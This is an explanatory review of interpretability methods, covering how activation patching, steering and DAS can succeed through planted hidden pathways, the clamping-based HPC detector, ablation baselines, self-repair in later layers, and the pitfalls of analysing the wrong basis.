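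An obvious test is to measure how far the overwritten activations lie from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation vector and the distance from a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every family of pathway. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones. They suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change.

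Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the direction of the error isn't stable. On the subject–verb task in the two Pythia models, the same measures scored between 0.47 and 0.62. Distance does carry some information when failed interventions are included. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural vector then identified pathway-dominated interventions with scores of 0.53 to 0.80. But this doesn't help a researcher interpret a successful intervention, because the failures have already been excluded.

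Grant and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate check, which adds the unnatural part of the edited activations to natural runs and measures how much the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. It did better in a small artificial network. When Liu and Chen set each detector there to catch 90% of the harmful interventions, the check wrongly flagged 4% of harmless changes, while the distance measures flagged at least 93%.

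Researchers already have tools that rely on distance at the site. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The library measures the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much natural activations vary along it, and flags a patch if this distance exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence harmful if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers. A genuine success also has a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish it from a harmful divergence. The distance threshold is also doubtful. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and follow a bell curve in each, an ordinary one lies about √4096 = 64 from the centre, so a literal threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything.

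### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the site. It needs only the model and some ordinary prompts:

1. Run the model on the prompts. For each answer, record the range of values that every MLP neuron after the site takes at the final position, leaving out the lowest and highest 0.1%.
2. Perform the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
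3. Repeat the intervention, but move any later neuron that leaves its natural range for that answer back to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer computes from clamped values.
4. Note the new logit difference, LD_clamped.

The score is the loss of margin relative to *M*, the median size of the logit difference on ordinary prompts:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / *M*.

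If clamping reduces the logit difference from 6 to 2, and *M* is 4, then HPC is 1. Unnatural activity contributed 4 to the intervention's logit difference, which equals the model's usual margin.

Grant and colleagues' small network from the previous section shows why this can work. Clamping unit 3 to its natural value of zero removes the whole effect in the first patched example but changes nothing in the second, which works through unit 1 at a natural value.

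The same clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for the silent, hijack and distributed families on every model and both tasks. The silent family is a weak test, because clamping a silent unit to zero is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how the label was produced. The hijack and distributed families are more informative. A variant that clamped only neurons that are almost never active scored 0.51 to 0.77 on them, because their pathways use neurons that are active on ordinary inputs. Measuring how unusual the later activations were, without clamping them, scored 0.57 to 0.94 across the three families. Clamping does better because it tests whether the answer depends on the unusual activity.

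Range clamping largely fails on in-range pathways, as expected. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1, but only one is ever high at a time. Setting both to 1 creates a state that never occurs naturally, yet neither neuron leaves its range. On the three larger models, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 for this family of pathways. Liu and Chen therefore tried projecting each later layer's activations onto a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural ones before clamping, which helped in some models but not in others.

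| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Range clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The ranges cover all four models and both tasks. For range clamping, the highest value in the in-range row comes from GPT-2 on the subject–verb task, and the lowest comes from Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task, where none of the detectors worked reliably.

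Combinations are also hard to study with ordinary patching. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component with output *a* that feeds another with output *b*. Patching the first moves both outputs along a line, say *b* = *ma* + *c*. Patching the second leaves *a* at its usual value, *a*₀. The product

(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*)

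is zero in every state that either experiment reaches. Two theories of the network that differ only by this term therefore predict the same results until someone patches both components at once. Real networks don't follow such lines exactly, so the term is small rather than zero. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, its average squared size was still more than ten times larger when Kadu and colleagues patched both components.

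*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the statistics of mediation. The measured effect of patching one component includes interactions that depend on the state of the others, so some components look more important than they are and others don't show up. But these interactions can be small. Kadu and colleagues found that in one well-studied pair of GPT-2 attention heads, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.6%.

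### Training looks for the easiest route

The risk of a wrong-mechanism result is greater when software searches for the intervention. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained planted pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes in the silent, hijack and distributed families were pathway-dominated, apparently because the planted pathway was easier to use than the model's own. On the subject–verb task, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

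Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified Pythia models, then applied its direction at varying strengths with these pathways present. Even though the direction came from a clean model, 39% to 63% of the gender successes were pathway-dominated. This fits the earlier warning about large doses, since they scaled some of the changes up to four times.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS, which could not use the 32 directions in which activations at the site vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On the gender task in GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples for the same three families, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that GPT-2 keeps a second copy of the gender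 signal.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which swapping activations along an added steering direction leaves the answer unchanged when two inputs belong to the same class, and changes it correctly when they do not. An intervention that meets these conditions passes the test DAS uses, regardless of how the network normally computes the answer.

Liu and Chen added a penalty during training to discourage such routes. The penalty grows with the distance between the later MLP activations and the subspace they occupy in natural runs with the intended answer, whereas Grant and colleagues' extra loss acts on the edited activations themselves. With the penalty, the success rate of ordinary DAS on GPT-2's gender task fell from 94–98% of examples to 87–89%. The pathway-dominated share of those successes fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%.

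This is a large improvement for a small loss of success, but it depends on a natural route being available. Under the penalty, restricted DAS still succeeded on 17% to 41% of gender examples for the same families, and at least 92% of those successes remained pathway-dominated. The experiment also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because ordinary DAS did not rely on them in these runs even without the penalty. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

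### Models with nothing planted

None of this shows that ordinary models contain hidden pathways that ordinary interventions use. To test for them, Liu and Chen applied range clamping to unmodified models and measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For full patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

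Restricted DAS results were more mixed. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of examples with only the main direction of variation and the usual DAS direction excluded. None of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument that a network can spread a genuine signal over many directions, so success outside the main ones is not by itself suspicious.

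In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes (32%) on the subject–verb task had an HPC above 1 when one main direction was excluded, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when four were excluded. On the gender task the shares were 14% and 12%, from about 70 successes each. All of these cases occurred at the final position in the text, at layer 20, and involved normally active neurons that the intervention had driven outside their range. Excluding 32 directions left only 2 such cases among 55 subject–verb successes, so the 30% figure depends heavily on how many directions are excluded.

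To find out what the count can detect, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. The threshold flagged between 80% and 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the silent, hijack and distributed families, but at most 2.6% for the in-range family. If natural pathways of the first three kinds are about as easy to detect as the planted ones, an observed share of 0.8% corresponds to a true share of about 1% at most. The count sets no useful limit for in-range pathways, because even if half of all successes depended on them, it would flag only about 1.3% of successes.

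The same control means that the 30% in Qwen2.5-7B could be too low. It could also be too high, because the control measures how many real cases the test catches but not how many false alarms it raises. Later parts of a network can compensate for a change, which distorts the effect of clamping. These interventions were also unusually large, 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as full patches at the same site. Liu and Chen call the flagged cases candidates, which seems right because nobody can switch off an unknown pathway to check them.

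HPC can also miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position, because it clamps MLP neurons only at the final position. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen examined only every second MLP layer after the site. The method needs a choice between known answers, because otherwise there is no obvious set of "natural runs with the same output" to supply the ranges.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

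Some researchers try to prevent unnatural states instead of detecting them afterwards, for example by limiting the size of the edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a control of this kind for steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The control rescales the vector to the length of the difference between the activations from a correct prompt and those from a shuffled one. If the effect disappears at this natural size, it depended on an unnaturally large vector.

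A change of natural size can still go in an unnatural direction. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop. Moving the activations in a straight line between two days takes them through the middle of the loop, where the model has no natural activations, and the model's probabilities jump between days that are not neighbours. When Wurgaft and colleagues instead moved the activations along a curve fitted to the loop, the probabilities passed through the days in order. Across four such tasks, the curved paths kept outputs on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than straight lines did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when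 steering a model's predictions about a distribution of numbers.

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce natural-looking outputs all along the path. The results lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight line did, though the match was far from complete. With DAS, by contrast, training for the right output led away from the natural mechanism. This search left less room for a hidden pathway because it had to match whole probability distributions instead of one answer, and it could use only 32 of the directions in which natural activations vary most.

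Fitting a curve requires knowing which concept varies and in what order. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activation vectors. To correct an edited vector, they mix it in equal parts with random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The diffusion model has learned what natural activations look like, so the result should be closer to them while keeping much of the intended change. When they treated natural activations from Llama 8B the same way and put the results back into Llama, its prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. Steered text was also more fluent at the same steering strength.

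The correction creates problems for experiments on mechanism. The corrected vector is a different intervention from the one the researcher designed, and the added noise reintroduces randomness unless both runs use the same draws. Luo and colleagues' method also handles each token separately, mainly at a single layer, so it can't detect an unnatural combination across positions. Most importantly, it corrects only the intervention site. Liu and Chen found that wrong-mechanism successes often lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes do, so the correction could leave them almost unchanged. Researchers who use such a correction should therefore still clamp the later layers and check whether the effect survives.

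## What should a removal or an added signal be compared with?

Subtracting the untouched run gives the exact effect of an intervention, but most interventions change more than one thing. Ablating a component removes what it would have computed and puts something else in its place, even if that is only a zero. Adding a vector to the activations introduces the intended content but also disturbs the activations by a certain amount. The subtraction measures both changes together, so the researcher has to choose a second comparison to separate them.

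### What to put in a component's place

Suppose the toy network, whose output is 2*a* + *b*, runs on two inputs, *x* = 12 and *x* = 10, with *y* = 1 in both. Activation *a* is 11 on the first and 9 on the second, and the outputs are 35 and 29. The mean of *a* is 10, and only its deviation from that mean, +1 or −1, carries information about which input the network received.

Zero ablation sets *a* to 0, and the outputs fall by 22 and 18. Most of this drop comes from losing the constant 10. Mean ablation sets *a* to 10, so one output falls by 2 and the other rises by 2. Resample ablation inserts the value from a randomly chosen input, which changes nothing half the time and shifts the output by 4 otherwise. The average squared change is 404 for zero ablation, 4 for mean ablation and 8 for resampling, although all three remove the same information.

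Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an ablation can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value itself misleads later components, either because it fits a different input or because it contradicts what other components provide. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage. If *M*(*x*) is the network's output, *M*ₐ(*x*) is its output with the component set to *a*, and *L* measures how far apart two outputs are, this constant is

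*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*ₐ(*x*), *M*(*x*)).

In the toy example, with squared error, *a*\* is the mean. Real networks are not linear, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than *a*\*. This includes randomly drawn replacements, because their expected damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than *a*\*. Any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of *a*\* must therefore be spoofing.

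Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with other names. The replacement fits the rest of the sentence, but it still carries some information about the original. The researcher also has to construct a match for every input.

Li and Janson compared these methods on the smallest GPT-2, using the earlier task of naming the person who receives an object. The last column below shows how much damage each method causes for the median attention head or MLP, as a multiple of the damage from the best constant.

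| Replacement | Question it answers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component outputs nothing at all? | 9.0 |
| Average | What does its variation between inputs contribute? | 3.0 |
| Value from a random input | What happens if it carries information about the wrong input? | 5.6 |
| Value from a matched input | What does the one changed detail contribute? | 1.1 |
| Best constant | How well could the rest of the network do without its information? | 1 |

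By this measure, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation did not come from lost information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation, probably because the zeros pushed later components outside their ordinary range.

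The best constant is also imperfect because it can carry whatever all the inputs in a task have in common, though not information specific to one input. If most of the right answers are large numbers, for example, training may find a constant that favours large numbers. The component would then look less important than it is, so the result is best read as a lower limit on its importance.

### When the baseline changed the conclusion

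In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. They ran the model on phrases such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then ran it again with random noise added to the subject so that it no longer predicted the answer. Finally, they restored some activations from the clean run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated this test on 145 pairs of facts, corrupting the prompt either with the original noise or by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak did not stand out with a replaced subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise for every number of layers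 they tried restoring together.

Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise does more than remove information. In the task with two names, certain attention heads copy the answer and normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When they swapped a name, these heads behaved the same way with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct these ones brought back the model's full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half after noise.

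Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are false, and on some arithmetic tasks the replacement method gave the sharper peak. But the original experiment's main conclusion was where factual recall happens, and that location depended heavily on the kind of corruption. Li and Janson later replaced the subject with a trained constant and found another pattern in the attention layers. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% under noise.

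How good a circuit looks can also depend on the baseline. Li and Janson compared two GPT-2 circuits that researchers had traced by hand with circuits found by software. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with the best constants, software found circuits of the same size with 29% and 42% less error. With the older baselines, the software-found circuits had 70–85% less error than the hand-traced ones, despite being smaller. The hand-traced circuits therefore look close to the best possible when the baseline is the best constants, but poor under the older baselines.

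These experiments used models from 2019 to 2021, so their exact figures are unlikely to hold for current ones, but the problem they exposed remains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, still cite patching's dependence on the corruption method as a reason to treat the choice of measurement as part of the evidence. Adding a second baseline takes only a few more runs, and a claim that holds against both a matched input and the mean is much safer than one tested against zeros alone.

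### Silenced and destroyed brain regions

Even with a well-chosen replacement, the rest of the system may react to the loss. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed how much this can matter in zebra finches. The brain region Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. The researchers injected a drug into five birds to temporarily silence neurons in Nif. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC.

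Permanently destroying Nif did much less lasting harm. Five birds with these lesions began to sing again two days after surgery, and their songs were similar to those from before the surgery. They had not sung in the meantime, so practice cannot explain the recovery.

In recordings from four birds that had lost most of Nif on one side, HVC's resting activity dropped at once and then recovered over several hours. The birds' songs were reliably back to normal by the second day. HVC could apparently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input. Otchy and colleagues found a similar contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice with a precise delay. Silencing the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill, but rats tested 5 to 10 days after a lesion there still had it.

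Temporary silencing can therefore exaggerate what a region contributes, while a lesion can hide its contribution because another region may take over. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements in primates. Permanent loss of either one causes only temporary deficits, but loss of both causes lasting ones, so a researcher who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Behavior can also recover without the system returning to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, songbirds eventually regained their songs after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC, but some activity there remained abnormal.

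A trained network's weights are fixed, so it cannot recover over several days. Any compensation happens within the same run, as later layers compute from the altered activations. A single measurement therefore combines the damage from unfamiliar input with any compensation for it.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers can separate a component's own contribution from the reaction of later components. *The Hydra Effect* defines two quantities for this. The total effect is the change in the output *Y* when the researcher sets component *Z* to *z*′ and lets everything after it recompute:

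TE = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′)) − *Y*(*u*).

For the direct effect, the researcher also holds all the other components, *M*, at the values *m*(*u*) that they had in the untouched run:

DE = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′, *M* = *m*(*u*))) − *Y*(*u*).

To freeze the later components, the researcher records their values during the untouched run and writes them back during the ablated run. Otchy and colleagues could record HVC after a lesion, but they could not hold it at its pre-lesion activity.

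In two small example networks, a component *p* feeds a later component *q*, and the output is *p* + *q*. In the backup network, *q* is the larger of 4 − *p* and zero. In the erasing network, *q* is −0.8*p*. On the chosen input, *p* is 5, and the ablation sets it to 0.

| | Backup network | Erasing network |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched run | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| *p* removed, *q* recomputes | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
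| *p* removed, *q* frozen | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Total effect | −1 | −1 |
| Direct effect | −5 | −5 |

The effects are identical in the two networks, and in both the reaction of *q* offsets 4 of the 5 points lost. But on the ordinary input, *q* contributes nothing in the backup network until the researcher removes *p*, while in the erasing network it already cancels most of *p*. The direct effect in the erasing network therefore overstates how much *p* adds to the ordinary output. The researcher can tell the networks apart by checking *q* in the untouched run, where it is 0 in the backup network and −4 in the erasing network.

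Freezing can itself put a network in a state that no input could produce. In the backup network, *q* is 4 whenever *p* is 0, but in the frozen run both are 0. Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that ablation alone may produce activations that are impossible on any input. Freezing adds a further mismatch, because the later components keep values that depended on the original *p*.

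This mismatch does little harm if the researcher freezes everything after the ablated component, since only the final step that produces the output then uses the combination. If some later components stay free, they also compute from the combination, and the result may include their response to an impossible state. In both cases, the direct effect measures how much *p* itself adds to the output and does not predict how the network would behave without *p*.

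### How much later layers restore

*The Hydra Effect* measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how this changed the direct effects of later layers on the model's top-ranked token.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more (backup). Some later MLP layers that normally lower the top token's score (erasure) also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the reaction was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier hypothesis attributed such backup to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the cause here, because the developers trained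 this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda asked whether the same happens for single attention heads on ordinary text. For several models, including Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the text on which the model had trained. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is

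−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. A single percentage for a head, or for a whole model, therefore leaves out this variation.

Part of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before producing its output, a language model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that measures the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller too, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda show that if nothing else reacts,

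change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

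The size of this rescaling also depends on the ablation baseline. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens after zero ablation, but on only about 91% of them after resampling. They recommend either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation.

In some newer models, neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even when nothing is ablated, which complicates the comparison. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors that two layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. GPT-2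 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

To test whether a layer causes the next layer to oppose it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer opposed it roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often added something in the missing direction instead, especially early in the network. The ordinary opposition resembles what the erasing network above does. The reaction to a full removal is more like that of the backup network, and Patrawala and colleagues note that it may have a separate cause.

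The cancellation also depended on direction, with the next layer almost completely reversing a change along some directions and reinforcing it along others. In these models, a layer's direct effect may therefore be a poor guide to its final contribution, and estimates of compensation from GPT-2 may not apply.

### Why the parts may not add up

In the backup network, the total effect equals the direct effect plus an indirect effect through later components, though this is not always true. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves *p* at its ordinary value and gives *q* the value it takes when *p* is gone. This makes the output 5 + 4 = 9, an indirect effect of +4. Adding the direct effect of −5 gives the total of −1.

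If the output is the larger of *p* and *q* instead of their sum, it is 5 in the untouched run, 4 after the ablation, and 0 after the ablation with *q* frozen. The total and direct effects are again −1 and −5, but the indirect effect is now zero, because the larger of 5 and 4 is still 5. The 4-point difference between the total and direct effects is therefore an interaction. Because *q* matters only when *p* is absent, testing *q* alone would never reveal this interaction.

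Liu and Chen also note, citing Vaidyanathan and colleagues' analysis of mediation, that such interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. For example, if the output contains *p* × *q*, raising both by 1 produces an interaction of 1, but raising both by 3 produces an interaction of 9. A matched input usually changes the activations less than zeros or heavy noise do, so it should produce less interaction. It will not remove interactions that the network uses on ordinary inputs, so the researcher has to patch both components together to study those.

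### A random direction of equal size

An added signal needs a different comparison. Biologists express the tag alone to check whether it produces the pattern without the protein. The closest counterpart in a network is a vector that points in a random direction but has the same length as the one under study and is added at the same layer and the same positions in the text.

Suppose a steering vector of length 8 makes a model give a polite answer to 40% of prompts that it normally answers rudely. The researcher draws 100 random vectors, scales each to length 8 and runs the same prompts with each one. If the random vectors produce polite answers 1–5% of the time, the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the result. If the rate is 35%, most of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model, whatever the vector's direction. Comparing the steered model only with the unmodified model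 would not distinguish these cases, because the unmodified model's answers are the same in both.

Comparison with a random vector matters most when the added vector is large, because a random vector of that size may well change the answers too. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering needed up to ten times a feature's highest observed value. They suggest that a smaller vector may fail because the next layer cancels it, but they did not test this.

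A random direction can also be too weak a comparison. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Natural activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so much of a random vector may have little effect on later layers. The choice of random vectors also affects how unusual the cancellation between neighbouring layers appears. If all directions were equally likely, a similarity of −0.2 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. When Patrawala and colleagues instead drew vectors from the layers' real outputs, a typical case was only about 3 standard deviations out.

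For steering, a stricter control would be the difference between activations on two unrelated prompts, scaled to the length of the steering vector. This has the structure of natural activations without the intended content. A steering vector that outperforms both kinds of control gives much better evidence that its direction matters.

### The error that a sparse autoencoder adds

A sparse autoencoder also adds a signal, although nobody intends it. If *h* is the original activation vector and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, feeding *ĥ* into the network amounts to adding the error *e* = *ĥ* − *h*. The matching random control is

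*h* + ‖*e*‖ *r*,

where *r* is a random direction of length 1. This point is exactly as far from *h* as the reconstruction is.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes Gurnee's 2024 finding that inserting an SAE's reconstruction harms the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as a random change of equal size, depending on the layer. The harm therefore depends on more than the size of the error. SAE training mainly minimizes that size, so an SAE that scores well in training may still disturb the network more than its score suggests.

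*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found that the errors are far from random. A linear formula predicted about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, from the original activation. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary does not simply remove the errors. A useful next control would keep the predictable part of the error and replace the rest with a random vector of the same length. If the damage fell sharply, the unpredictable part would be responsible.

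Researchers often insert an SAE's reconstruction and then ablate one of its features. The ablated run should be compared with the reconstructed run, not the untouched one. In the toy network with *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, the untouched output is 5 and the reconstruction lowers it to 4.8. Suppose that removing a feature then sets *a* to zero, which lowers the output to 3. The feature contributes 1.8, the difference between 4.8 and 3. Comparing with the untouched run would give 2, which includes 0.2 from the SAE's error. The figure of 1.8 is exact for that feature, whether or not the feature is a sensible unit for describing the network.

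## How can exact measurements mislead when the basis is wrong?

Ablating a neuron or an SAE feature gives an exact figure for its effect, but the figure doesn't show whether that neuron or feature is a good unit for describing the network. Repeating measurements reduces random error, but it can't correct the error of dividing the network into the wrong parts, because each repetition uses the same division.

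### Two signals in two neurons

In a new toy example, *a* and *b* are signals, and a network stores them in two neurons:

*n*₁ = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *n*₂ = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

The output is (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2, which equals *a*. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the neurons' values are about 2.83 and 1.41, and the output is 3. Setting only the first neuron to zero lowers the output to 1, and setting only the second to zero lowers it to 2. The drops of 2 and 1 add to exactly 3, so a researcher could easily conclude that the first neuron holds two-thirds of *a* and the second holds one-third.

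Other values of *b* give different shares, although *b* has no effect on the output. With *a* still at 3, the drops are:

| *b* | Drop from zeroing *n*₁ | Drop from zeroing *n*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 |

Averaging over many inputs hides the problem. Suppose *b* varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2. The drop from zeroing the first neuron is (3 + *b*)/2, which averages 1.5 and has a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 inputs the standard error is 0.01, so the researcher can confidently report that the first neuron holds half of *a*. Mean ablation uses a better replacement value, but it doesn't help either. It sets the first neuron to 3/√2. When *b* = 1, this changes the output from 3 to 2.5, which looks like evidence that the output depends on *b*.

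The results are much simpler in a rotated basis with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The activation's component is exactly *a* along the first direction and exactly *b* along the second. Removing the first direction always lowers the output to zero, and removing the second never changes it.

The measurements on single neurons were still correct. Someone who wants to know what happens if the first neuron fails needs the figure of 2. The mistake was to treat that figure as the neuron's share of *a*.

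Trained networks can have the same problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm checks each pair first and then compares the two results. Earlier work by Geiger and others had found no groups of neurons that behaved like these results. The algorithm's structure appeared after a rotation of one hidden layer's activations.

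### Every transistor in view

A basis can also be wrong because its units are too small. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early games console used a nearly identical one. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect, and written a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and wire. The simulation is deterministic and fully observable, so Jonas and Kording had the same advantages as interpretability researchers. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

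In the lesion experiment, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game, and checked whether the chip drew the first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the argument. No transistor on the chip specialises in a game, although by the usual logic of lesion studies, the 186 that each mattered for only one game might look like "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game may or may not need a particular transistor before it displays its first picture. The simulator would give the same 186 transistors every time, but Jonas and Kording expect that such findings would not apply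 to other games.

Jonas and Kording's other analyses also produced patterns like those seen in brains. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting brightness. Different regions of the chip had their own rhythms of average activity, which were by-products of the computation. They also tested statistically whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. The test correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction.

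When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those findings were true but fell far short of what an engineering student learns, which is that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to circuits that add or store them. That explanation refers to registers and adders and hardly mentions individual transistors.

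Jonas and Kording discuss several objections. One is that brains differ from processors, because neurons have far more inputs than transistors and work with far more parallelism. Jonas and Kording accept that this calls for caution, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a more complicated system. Their experiments also covered only the start of three games, each of which uses many operations at once. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. They also applied the methods in a standard, fairly naive way, and newer methods might find more of the hierarchy.

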